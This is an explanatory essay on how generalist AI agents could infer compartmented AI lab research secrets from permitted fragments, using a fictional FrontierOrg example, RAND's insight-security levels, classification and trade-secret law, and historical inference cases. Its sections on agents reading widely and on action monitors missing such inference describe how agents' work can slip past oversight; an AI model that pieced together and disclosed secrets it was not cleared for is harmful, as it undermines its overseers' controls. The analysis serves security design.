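# Mosaic inference of withheld research secrets by generalist AI agents

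## Research secrets, compartments and the agents that work across them

Mosaic inference means working out a withheld secret by combining fragments, none of which discloses it alone. Soldiers, spies and designers of secure databases have worried about it for decades, and AI laboratories now worry about a version of it too. A laboratory can try to protect a new training technique by showing each worker only the part that a task requires. But many of the workers are now AI agents, which move between projects and know much of the published literature, so a part may be enough for them to guess the rest.

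### What the laboratories are hiding

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) in July 2026. The report calls these secrets algorithmic insights and defines them as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include new model architectures, better ways of cleaning training data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's preferences between answers to shape a model after its main training run), and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run or better at using tools. The definition covers both ideas and their working implementations, a distinction that matters for inference because guessing an idea is easier than rebuilding its implementation. The definition excludes raw datasets, computing power and knowledge that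 is already public, unless a company has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, also fall outside the category of research secrets. They are the natural comparison because RAND wrote a security framework for them in 2024. Weights are a very large file, which a laboratory can keep on servers and bar from laptops, as the framework requires from its second level upwards. An insight is harder to contain. The same training recipe may exist as code on a developer's drive, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the memories of half a dozen researchers, and each copy is vulnerable to a different kind of theft.

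Of the 44 lines of attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, 38 carry over from the theft of model weights. The six new ones include former employees, looking at a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of people in seemingly innocent conversation. Any of these could leak an idea, though none would get a file of weights out of the building. The notes on how the experts described insights include the remark that an insight "can be shared in a 30-minute call". Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

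The loss would also differ in kind, because stolen weights give their new owner one model that works immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the owner trains afterwards, provided the owner has the chips, data and engineers to use it. According to RAND's report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year.

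Not all insights are equally hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them by six properties, of which the first four bear on security and the last two on how much an adversary would want them:

- **Size.** A few lines of pseudocode fit in one person's memory; a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines does not.
- **Access.** Some techniques stay within a small team, while others are useless until engineers across the company apply them.
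- **Medium.** An insight may live in code, documents, slides, deployed systems or heads, and this determines how a thief would go about getting it.
- **Observability.** Outsiders could see from the products alone that some models reason at length before answering. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.
- **Transferability.** A method that works across many models and tasks is worth more to a thief than a niche one.
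- **Shelf life.** An advantage ends when the technique becomes obsolete or when somebody else discovers it independently.

RAND wrote this list with theft in mind, but much of it also applies to inference. A small insight leaves little to work out, and an observable one gives outsiders clues. If an insight has a short shelf life because rivals are likely to find it within months, the public literature already points towards it, and a well-read person with a few hints may find it sooner. The report finds no strong link between an insight's importance and how easy it is to defend.

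### Five levels of separation

Because ideas can't be physically locked away, RAND's main remedy is to limit who knows which part of them. A compartment is a body of information open only to a named list of people and systems. The list follows the need-to-know rule, which grants access only to those whose tasks require it. Even a chief scientist whom everyone trusts is kept out of a compartment if their work doesn't require access.

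The report sets out five insight security levels. They are cumulative, and each answers to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds to compartmentalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Nothing; this level is ordinary security hygiene |
| 2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, which depends on managers and habit |
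| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Documented compartments with codewords, access lists that software enforces, separate non-disclosure agreements, monitoring of transfers |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, few or no shared systems, tracking of copied files |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings and suppliers, staff who work in one compartment only, transfers by hand under a two-person rule |

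These levels rest on expert judgement. Twenty specialists rated attacks and defences in and around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adjusted the levels where the ratings showed a defence was too weak or too strong for its attacker. The participants agreed strongly that insights need compartments, but disagreed on whether the strictest measures justify the burden they place on research. Most of them came from security; the tally of their expertise has four entries each for security engineering and security leadership, and one each for AI research and AI safety. The levels are therefore a good guide to what security professionals expect of human thieves and insiders, but a weaker guide to what an AI system inside the organisation might deduce.

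### ALPINE and SUMMIT

RAND's report illustrates the levels by following one request through an imaginary company called FrontierOrg. The company's training-process team has developed a recipe, a particular combination of techniques and settings, that brings a model to a given capability with much less computing power than competitors need. The saving is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Dr. Chen works on another team, which curates training data. To decide what data to prioritise next, she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the composition of the data. She has a legitimate need for this information, but it is information about the secret recipe.

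With no compartments, she asks on Slack, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 the company encrypts and logs the exchange, but any employee who can log in can still open the repository, and she reads the full recipe there. At level 2, the first at which anyone withholds information, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but not the recipe.

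At level 3 the two teams become compartments with codewords that don't describe their work: ALPINE for the training process and SUMMIT for data curation. Dr. Chen never sees an ALPINE document. The owner of ALPINE authorises a transfer, and a researcher cleared for ALPINE writes a sanitised summary, which leaves out the protected details so that it can pass to another compartment. The company's monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At level 4 two ALPINE staff must approve the request, the summary carries a marker unique to its recipient, and software tracks any document that Dr. Chen bases on it. By level 5 she does not know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who see no technical content handle her request, two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people watch its transfer to SUMMIT on a storage device.

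From level 2 to level 5, almost everything around the message becomes more secure, but the message itself hardly changes. Dr. Chen still reads an account of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the composition of the data, because she needs that information to do her job.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that at level 4 full control of SUMMIT's servers "yields nothing about ALPINE", because ALPINE's data are protected by different keys. This is right about ALPINE's files but goes too far about its secret, since SUMMIT's servers also hold the summary, which is about the recipe. They are more careful about level 3, where they write that the attacker gets a description of how the recipe responds to data but not the recipe itself. How useful that description is depends on who reads it.

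Suppose the summary reports a large saving when the data mix easy and difficult texts, and almost no saving when all the texts are about equally difficult (RAND's scenario doesn't include this detail). A reader who knew the published work on curriculum learning, which presents training examples in order of difficulty, would suspect that the recipe sorts or weights examples by difficulty. That suspicion might be wrong, and even if it were right, the reader would still be far from a working recipe, which also needs a measure of difficulty, a schedule and many tuned settings. If the same reader then saw a request from ALPINE's engineers for more storage to record how badly the model predicts each example throughout training, the reader would be more confident in the guess and would have a candidate for the measure of difficulty, the model's prediction error.

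The summary and the storage request are both fragments, meaning items that the reader is allowed to see and that bear on the secret without stating it. Combining them to infer the secret is mosaic inference. Dr. Chen could do this too, and researchers on neighbouring teams surely guess at each other's work often, so compartments have never fully prevented it.

### When an agent does the reading

A generalist agent is an AI system that works with tools over many steps and that its owner uses on many different projects. If FrontierOrg gives such an agent the task of planning SUMMIT's next dataset, the agent receives the same summary that Dr. Chen would have received. Dr. Chen would probably never open the storage request, because she has no reason to and little time. An agent can easily read every ticket and log that its permissions allow, and may do so simply to be thorough. It also has broader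 knowledge. Dr. Chen knows her own speciality well and the neighbouring ones somewhat, while a model trained on the open literature has learned techniques from fields she never studied. If the recipe is a new combination of published parts, that breadth helps the agent guess it.

The same model may also be working inside ALPINE at the same time. The two sessions share weights but do not automatically share what they have read, so ALPINE's documents reach the SUMMIT session only if something connects the two, such as a common memory or a search tool with overly broad permissions. RAND's report warns of one such connection, in which coding assistants show compartmented material to users without clearance for it. A careful laboratory can look for these connections and remove them, but the inference from the summary would still be possible because it uses only what SUMMIT is allowed to see.

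RAND's strictest rules are mostly about people. Staff sign a non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, and at level 5 they cannot have access to two top compartments at once and may have to observe a cooling-off period before moving. It is not obvious how most of these rules would apply to a model. Some of the technical rules carry over. For example, the level 4 rule against shared services would presumably prohibit an agent platform that served both ALPINE and SUMMIT. The wider field considers this work unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks frameworks for granting and auditing AI agents' permissions third in importance among AI security needs. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped with the ranking.

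Agents already do a large part of the work in at least two leading laboratories, if the laboratories' own figures are right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio of agent to human workdays shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still steer the agents a good deal, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

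Anthropic published its own figures on 17 September. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company estimates its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic borrowed its scale from the research group Epoch AI, and "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude does not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were busy at any given moment on the company's most-used internal platform. These figures are also self-reported, and according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* the index behind the 26 per cent is a prototype that Anthropic built from internal work records such as Slack messages.

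These figures all measure volume, not how many projects a single agent reads across, which is the number that would matter most for compartments. OpenAI's post comes closer when it reports that attendance has fallen this year at several teams' office hours, where researchers from elsewhere could bring their broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also declined in one of the main channels where researchers seek technical support from other teams. OpenAI presents this as a sign of productivity, and the evidence is partly anecdotal, but the change also matters for secrecy. At level 2, the protection of FrontierOrg's recipe depends on a team leader who hears Dr. Chen's question and decides how much to tell her. When the question goes to an agent instead, no such person is in the conversation, and the outcome depends on what the agent can read and put together.

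The usual monitoring might also miss this kind of inference. Raj reports that Anthropic passes every action of its agents through an automated monitor before the action takes effect, and that in August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Mint adds that a separate system later reviews activity for behaviour that builds up gradually across several agents. These systems can catch an agent that opens a forbidden file or sends data to the wrong place, but an agent in SUMMIT that has read the summary, the storage request and the open literature has done neither. Its log shows permitted reads and perhaps, if it wrote down its reasoning, a good guess at ALPINE's idea. Human reviewers might recognise that idea if it turned up in SUMMIT's code, but their attention is limited. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had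 become the bottleneck inside the company.

FrontierOrg can therefore do everything that RAND's report asks, and the summary can leave ALPINE with every protected detail removed. It is still unclear whether a reader could work out the recipe from the summary, and if so, whether they would get only the general idea or a version that runs.

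## What counts as a mosaic: compilation, aggregation, inference and plain leakage

Neither the summary that left ALPINE nor the engineers' storage request contains any protected detail. A security officer who wanted to keep the two apart would have to argue that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. The US government has a written rule for such cases. It allows classification by compilation, which means treating a collection as secret because it reveals something its separate items do not.

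### The rule on compilations

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), the White House order on how American agencies classify national security information, covers compilations in section 1.7(e). The order defines a compilation as an aggregation of existing unclassified items. Officials may classify a compilation, but do not have to, if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. NASA's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), is nearly identical.

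The order would not cover ALPINE's recipe, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and officials may not use it to restrain competition. But a laboratory faces much the same decision whenever it lets a document out of a compartment, so it is useful to test the recipe against the three conditions.

A collection of items does not meet the first condition just by being large. A year of storage requests from all over FrontierOrg might reveal no relationship that anyone cared about. But ALPINE's summary and its one storage request, read alongside the published work on curriculum learning, suggest that ALPINE uses prediction error to sort or weight its examples, a relationship that neither document states.

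The second condition is that the relationship itself must deserve protection. Under the order, the classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. The damage from disclosing the full recipe is easy to describe, since a rival could copy the saving. The damage from disclosing the bare idea of ordering examples by prediction error is harder to describe, because researchers have published versions of it. But a rival cannot learn from journals that FrontierOrg tried the idea at full scale and that it worked. Knowing this would help the rival choose which of many published ideas to devote computing power to, so the result probably deserves protection too, though less than the schedule and the tuned settings do. A laboratory that applies this condition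 has to decide whether it is protecting the recipe, the idea or the fact that the idea worked.

The third condition separates a compilation from a single document that discloses the secret by itself. If the summary stated that the recipe sorts examples by difficulty, FrontierOrg would have to restrict the summary, and compilation would not be at issue. The condition is hard to apply because section 1.7(e) does not say to whom a document must "reveal" the secret. A human classifier can judge by imagining a typical colleague, but a document that does not reveal the secret to Dr. Chen may reveal it to a better-read agent.

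The rule also works best when someone can review the compilation. An official can read a finished report, see that it reveals something sensitive and classify it. But an agent assembles its own compilation for each task, in minutes, and usually nobody reviews it before the agent draws its conclusions.

### The mosaic argument in court

American judges adopted the idea as a reason to defer to the government on classification. Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and began writing a book about it. The government went to court to make him submit his writings for review, as he had agreed to do when he joined. In *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit enforced the agreement for classified information that was not already public. The judges declined to second-guess the agency's classifications, partly because the significance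 of one item may depend on knowing many others. Something "trivial to the uninformed", they wrote, may matter greatly to a person with a broad view. Judge Craven agreed with the result but would have let courts review a classification, presuming it reasonable unless the challenger proved otherwise.

The mosaic metaphor appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the alleged interception of their international messages by the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications. The government refused to confirm or deny that it had any of the messages, and the plaintiffs replied that a yes or no would reveal nothing about methods. The court called this naive. It reasoned that a foreign organisation that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could work out which circuits the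 agency was monitoring if it learned whose messages the agency had acquired and whose it had not. Intelligence work, the judges wrote, was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger affairs. They quoted the passage from *Marchetti* in support and upheld the government's refusal.

In *CIA v. Sims* (1985) the U.S. Supreme Court extended the argument to institutions, and a remark made thirteen years earlier about the limits of judges' knowledge became a ground for withholding facts that looked innocuous. The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme of research into brainwashing and the use of drugs. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the names of the researchers, and of their universities and other institutions, from a request under the Freedom of Information Act. As the Justice Department had argued in its brief, an observer who knew the field could often deduce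 a researcher from the institution. The justices gave the example of an obscure but public Eastern European technical journal, whose value as a source could be spoiled by disclosing that the CIA subscribed to it. They also noted that even an explanation of why information must stay secret could be useful to a foreign service.

In a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, David Pozen, then a Yale law student with an article on the subject about to appear, accepted that harmless information can become dangerous in the context of other information. But he objected that the mosaic argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". The government need only suppose that some adversary holds the missing pieces, which an opponent can hardly disprove. The argument is therefore tempting to agencies whose other grounds for secrecy are weak. Pozen's worst example was *North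 Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings to the public without asking what any particular hearing might disclose. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the uncontroversial observation that small facts can combine into significant ones from lawyers' usual use of it as an argument for doing something. According to the law site Just Security, after the September 2001 attacks the government increasingly used the argument to resist requests for information.

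Pozen's interviewer, Brooke Gladstone, raised the usual reply that the agencies that collect and analyse this material are best placed to know which pieces fit together. The Supreme Court had made a similar point in *Sims*, writing that the CIA's director, unlike judges, knows "the whole picture". Pozen answered that courts should defer to agencies without abandoning review. He pointed to *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of warrants that it did not have to disclose immediately to their targets. The government argued that adversaries could learn from the pattern, but the court did its own analysis and ordered the release. Pozen knew of no other freedom-of-information case that the government had lost after making the mosaic argument.

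The reply is a good reason to listen to an agency but not to defer to it entirely, because outsiders who see the agency's evidence can still reasonably disagree with it. In *Halkin*, Judge Bazelon had read the secret affidavits when he voted, unsuccessfully, for the full court to rehear the case. He was not persuaded that admitting the interception of telegrams would do harm, partly because so much about the operation was already public, and he accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief". The trial judge, who had heard the NSA's secret testimony, was also unconvinced about the telegrams.

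Pozen's objection loses some of its force inside a laboratory, because the reader is no longer an unknown adversary. FrontierOrg can give the summary and the storage request to the agent that SUMMIT uses and see what it concludes. A successful attempt shows that the danger is real, though a failed one proves little about next year's model. The reply to Pozen is also weaker here. The CIA's director may have known the whole picture, but compartments exist to make sure that almost nobody at FrontierOrg does. The ALPINE researcher who writes the summary knows the recipe but not what else SUMMIT can read, and SUMMIT's staff don't know the recipe. To judge whether the summary was safe, either side would need to learn what the need-to-know rule keeps from it. Nor can FrontierOrg withhold everything that might conceivably contribute to a mosaic, since Dr. Chen needs the summary to choose her data.

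### Secret combinations of public parts

American trade-secret law also deals with secrets made of public parts, though usually to decide whether an owner can sue after a secret has been lost. In the Second Circuit's *Imperial Chem. Indus. Ltd. v. Nat'l Distillers & Chem. Corp* (1965), a licensee argued that a process for making polyethylene in a stirred reactor could not be secret because most of the reactor's components were public. The court applied the rule that a unique combination of public elements can still be a trade secret if the unified process gives its owner a competitive advantage. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gives the example of a secret process for mixing known chemicals. The rule also covers software, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Reaffirms Protection for Combination Trade Secrets* (2018), a law firm's note on a case about two flowcharts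 of ticket-price rules.

ALPINE's recipe is this sort of secret. Every technique in it might come from a published paper, and FrontierOrg could still own the combination and its settings as a trade secret. But the U.S. Code (2021) protects the information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Its value must also come from being neither generally known nor "readily ascertainable through proper means" by others who could profit from it.

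If a competitor's strong model could assemble the same combination from published papers in an afternoon, the competitor's lawyers would have an obvious argument that the combination was readily ascertainable. Their argument would be weaker if the model had needed ALPINE's summary, because that document was never public and its recipients owed the company confidentiality. Memorising the recipe would not help a departing employee, because under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, memorised information can still be a trade secret.

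The status of a single fragment is more contested. In *Caudill Seed* (2022), a scientist took files from his employer to a competitor, which then produced a similar product very quickly. The appeals court wrote that a defendant need not acquire "each atom of a combination trade secret" to be liable. Graves (2025), in *The Part for the Whole in Trade Secret Law*, accepts the outcome but objects to the wording. He argues that the statutes impose liability for taking or using a trade secret, so a piece that is not itself secret should remain free to use. Otherwise, a drug company with a secret set of research targets could stop a former scientist from working on one molecule that everyone in the field already discusses. Neither *Caudill Seed* nor the second case he criticises went that far, but he worries about how later plaintiffs will use the language.

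Graves and Pozen both worry that the owner of a sensitive whole will claim control over all its ordinary parts. A laboratory can do this too. If FrontierOrg declared curriculum learning off limits because ALPINE relies on it, the ban would stop SUMMIT from using public knowledge and would also be a strong clue that ALPINE uses the technique.

### Four ways a secret can reach a reader

People use the word "mosaic" for several different failures, and a laboratory that confuses them will apply the wrong remedy. In each of the following cases, an agent in SUMMIT ends up with information that was meant to stay within ALPINE.

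| | What happens | Example at FrontierOrg | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | The secret itself reaches the reader | A search tool with overly broad permissions returns ALPINE's design document | Correct permissions |
| Aggregation | The reader gathers a collection that is more sensitive than its items | The agent lists every computing job that ALPINE booked in six months, and the total shows how heavily the company is betting on the recipe | A limit on collecting, or a restriction on the finished list |
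| Inference | The reader deduces the secret from fragments | The agent combines the summary, the storage request and published papers, and concludes that ALPINE weights examples by prediction error | Withholding or altering a fragment |
| Independent discovery | The reader finds the technique without any fragment | The agent, told to cut training costs, tries published ideas and arrives at the same weighting | Nothing that ALPINE could have withheld |

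Section 1.7(e) can cover both aggregation and inference if the result is a new relationship worth protecting. Database designers encounter aggregation when a set of records deserves a higher classification than any one record. In practice, inference differs from aggregation because it can go wrong. An agent that adds up ALPINE's computing jobs needs only a complete list and correct arithmetic, while one that deduces a training method from a storage request has to choose between explanations, several of which may fit.

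To tell inference from independent discovery, FrontierOrg can run the agent again without ALPINE's fragments. If the agent still arrives at the weighting, it didn't need the fragments, but if it fails to over many runs, they mattered. Nobody could run this test on Dr. Chen, who can't be made to forget a summary. The test can mislead if the company has trained its model on internal documents. The model might then reproduce ALPINE's method in a session that contains no fragments, which would look like independent discovery but would be leakage through the training data.

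Some cases don't fit the table well. Suppose the storage request had nothing to do with the recipe, and ALPINE's engineers wanted the space to trace a fault in their logging software. The agent misreads the request as evidence of a training method, guesses that prediction error is the measure of difficulty, and happens to be right. This may count as inference by the rerun test, because the agent would not have made the guess without the request. But the request carried no information about the recipe, and an agent that reasons this way will usually be wrong. FrontierOrg should not conclude from one lucky guess that its storage requests reveal its methods.

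It should still protect the guess. The judges in *Marchetti* held that "rumor and speculation" are not equivalent to prior disclosure, and that the government may still stop a person in a position to know from confirming them. That makes sense for a spy's identity, which outsiders struggle to check, but anyone with enough chips can test a training method. A competitor who obtains the lucky guess can run a small experiment, and if the method makes training cheaper, it no longer matters how bad the agent's reasons for the guess were. FrontierOrg has more protection when a method's effect appears only in very large runs, because testing it is expensive.

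A refusal can be a fragment too. Suppose SUMMIT's agent asks ALPINE's owner how the saving changes with the length of the texts, their language and their difficulty, and the owner answers the first two questions but refuses the third. Nobody has leaked anything, but the agent has learned which part is sensitive. This is why the government in *Halkin* would neither confirm nor deny any interception, whether or not it had taken place. ALPINE's owner could copy this policy by refusing all three questions, but the summary would then be much less useful.

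The boundary between leakage and inference also depends on the reader. A summary that leaks a secret to a curriculum-learning specialist may be only a fragment that other readers have to puzzle over. It is sensible for a laboratory to assume the most capable reader who will see the document, which increasingly means an agent. That standard is stricter than the one human classifiers have used, so fewer summaries will pass it.

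### From inference to harm

An agent that infers ALPINE's method does no damage if it finishes SUMMIT's dataset plan without using or recording the conclusion and its session then ends, because nobody has learned the method. The White House order defines "access" as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, so on a literal reading an agent that could deduce the secret already has access to it. But an unauthorised disclosure requires a communication or physical transfer to an unauthorised recipient, and that has not happened here. Such a disclosure can happen in three ways.

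In the most innocent case, the agent writes its inference into ordinary work. The dataset plan recommends texts of mixed difficulty and explains that the training team seems to weight examples by prediction error. Everyone in SUMMIT reads the plan, and the agent probably didn't know that the sentence was sensitive. Under the order, government employees without authority to classify must protect anything they produce that they believe needs classification and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. FrontierOrg could similarly instruct its agents to keep guesses about other compartments out of their work and send them to a security officer instead. But an agent outside ALPINE doesn't know exactly what ALPINE protects, so it will fail to report some sensitive guesses and report many worthless ones. And if the officer deletes only that sentence from the plan,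 an attentive reader of both versions learns that it was probably true.

A person without clearance may also ask for the inference directly. A curious employee, or one paid by a competitor, might ask the agent what ALPINE is likely to be doing. If the agent can read more than the employee can, its answer may include leaked material as well as deductions. The company can prevent that leakage by limiting the agent to the employee's own permissions. The agent can still make deductions from documents the employee could have read anyway, and permissions don't limit how widely or patiently it reads them. FrontierOrg could tell the agent to refuse questions about ALPINE. But Dr. Chen's legitimate question, which data to collect given what the summary reports, requires much of the same reasoning about how the recipe behaves. A dishonest employee can ask that question too and read the answer for hints.

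Finally, an outsider may steal the conclusion after the agent has reached it. Once the agent records its guess in a working note, SUMMIT's servers hold a plain sentence about the recipe, which the separate keys that protect ALPINE's files at level 4 do not protect. The thief needs neither the fragments nor any skill in machine learning. For the thief this is plain leakage, even though no ALPINE document left its compartment. Deleting the agent's notes would reduce the risk, but security staff need records of its reasoning to notice that it has inferred anything. FrontierOrg would have to guard those records as ALPINE material, which would mean barring SUMMIT's own staff from reading parts of what their agent wrote.

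## Secret designs worked out from public information

FrontierOrg and its recipe are imaginary, but outsiders have worked out real secrets from public information. A few of these attempts are documented well enough to show what the outsiders needed. The best-known attempts involved nuclear weapons, whose designs the American government guarded far more closely than any company guards a training method. A more recent one involved OpenAI's first reasoning model.

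### The economist and the share prices

In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND. His colleagues in physics and engineering knew which material was essential to the new hydrogen bomb but would not tell him, so he set out to learn it without them. He had a list of four or five candidate metals. In about ten minutes, he found the companies that produced them in a government yearbook, and a stockbroker gave him their share prices. One company's shares had risen steeply while the others had barely moved, and he correctly inferred that its metal was the one used. Two days after he circulated a memorandum on his finding, RAND told him to withdraw it. The memorandum is lost, so the story depends on accounts Alchian gave decades later, which *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) collects and checks.

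Alchian's memory of the prices was not quite right. He recalled a rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. Newhard found in old newspapers that the shares began 1953 at $5.25 and ended it at $5.125, after a low of $3.50 in September. The steep rise came early the next year, from $8.875 on the last trading day before the bomb test of 1 March 1954 to $13.125 three weeks after the test. Newhard takes this as confirmation of Alchian's account, and anyone watching in those months would have noticed the right company. But on 28 January the *Wall Street Journal* had called the same metal the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, and *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952. If Alchian was watching the rise of early 1954, he may have learned little from the share price that he couldn't have read in the press.

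Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tests whether the shares departed from their usual behaviour in the earlier period, late 1953. The simplest version of the test finds a departure from mid-November to mid-December, which supports Alchian. But when Struby also uses data from later in 1954 to define usual behaviour, the departure is generally not significant until the end of March. Investors also had an ordinary reason to buy, since the company reported on 30 November that its earnings per share for nine months had risen from 3 cents to 26.

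Alchian therefore guessed correctly among a handful of options, on modest evidence, and he learned nothing about how to use the metal. Newhard suggests that insiders may have been buying the shares, in which case the price already reflected their combined private information when Alchian looked at it. For anyone at RAND who had read the memorandum, the order to withdraw it was probably better evidence than the prices.

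### Three physicists at Livermore

The nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a more deliberate test, called the Nth Country Experiment, between the spring of 1964 and April 1967. It asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only the open literature, to learn how easily another country might do the same. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has published the surviving documents. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three years and about three person-years of effort.

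The organisers worried that colleagues might unintentionally give the answer away through what James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, called "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". They therefore isolated the team and allowed it to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing. The physicists had no secret documents, but Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that they could submit a written request for a test, and anonymous bomb designers who knew the secret would calculate the outcome and send it back. A real country would have had to build and fire the test pieces itself.

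They said they had two advantages over the scientists who built the first bombs during the war. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of later publications on the relevant physics. Frank also credited their ability. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested that they could not, because the laboratory's selection process meant these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

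It is hard to say whether they succeeded. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the laboratory's critique, though heavily censored, disagrees with two of the team's figures and calls confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. The best evidence of success he found was Dobson's memory, decades later, of Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success, though it may not have been a failure either.

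The records that the National Security Archive has since published weaken that conclusion somewhat. In his introduction to the classified briefings that followed the experiment, Frank told officials that its success was one of only two facts about it that were not secret. A State Department notice from the same period called the design workable. Unlike Dobson's recollection, these statements are contemporary, but Frank helped to run the experiment and the State Department was repeating what the organisers had told it. The calculations that would settle whether the design would have worked are still censored, and nobody built the device. The design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make, but the team could not tell from its own work whether it was right.

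### Born secret

The three physicists were supposed to see nothing secret, but they needed security clearances because the law would classify whatever they came up with. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor restrict all data on the design of nuclear weapons from the moment the data exist, whoever produces them, until the government releases them. Lawyers call this the born-secret doctrine, and unlike the White House order on classification, it covers even an outsider's deductions. In 1976, the government classified a bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had drawn up from public sources.

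The doctrine came before a court three years later because of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner with no clearance and little scientific training. Over about six months he read public material, toured weapons plants with permission and interviewed people who worked in the industry. His article, written for the magazine *The Progressive*, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. At the government's request, federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March 1979 (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*), then replaced that order with a preliminary injunction later that month. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us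 all".

*The United States vs. The Progressive* reproduces statements from the case showing that the secret's basic concept took up only eleven lines of Morland's manuscript. According to one statement, a panel of experts might well conclude that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could work it out from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

The government's efforts to contain the secret also drew attention to the public sources that revealed it. According to EBSCO, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs publicly available at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the government then reclassified them and closed the library. Physicists at another laboratory, Argonne, wrote to a senator identifying public sources that revealed the idea. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed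 it. Readers of the letter no longer had to search thousands of documents for the few that mattered. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a recording from MPR (1979) that the injunction forbade him even to confirm or deny what others had published. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* had also sent a reporter to public libraries.

The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No higher court ruled on the doctrine. By suing, the government had indicated to foreign weapons designers that an amateur's guess was worth reading, but not that every part of it was correct. Morland published his own corrections the following month.

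Laboratories have no equivalent of the "born secret" doctrine. A competitor who independently works out a laboratory's combination of public techniques may use it, even if that combination is a trade secret.

### From o1 to R1 and Kimi k1.5

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the post announcing it, explained that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train the chain of thought, but described this method only in general terms. Graphs in the post showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with longer thinking. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12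 per cent. The post also included several complete chains of thought.

OpenAI withheld the training algorithm for o1, the method of computing rewards, the data and the amount of computing power. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning.

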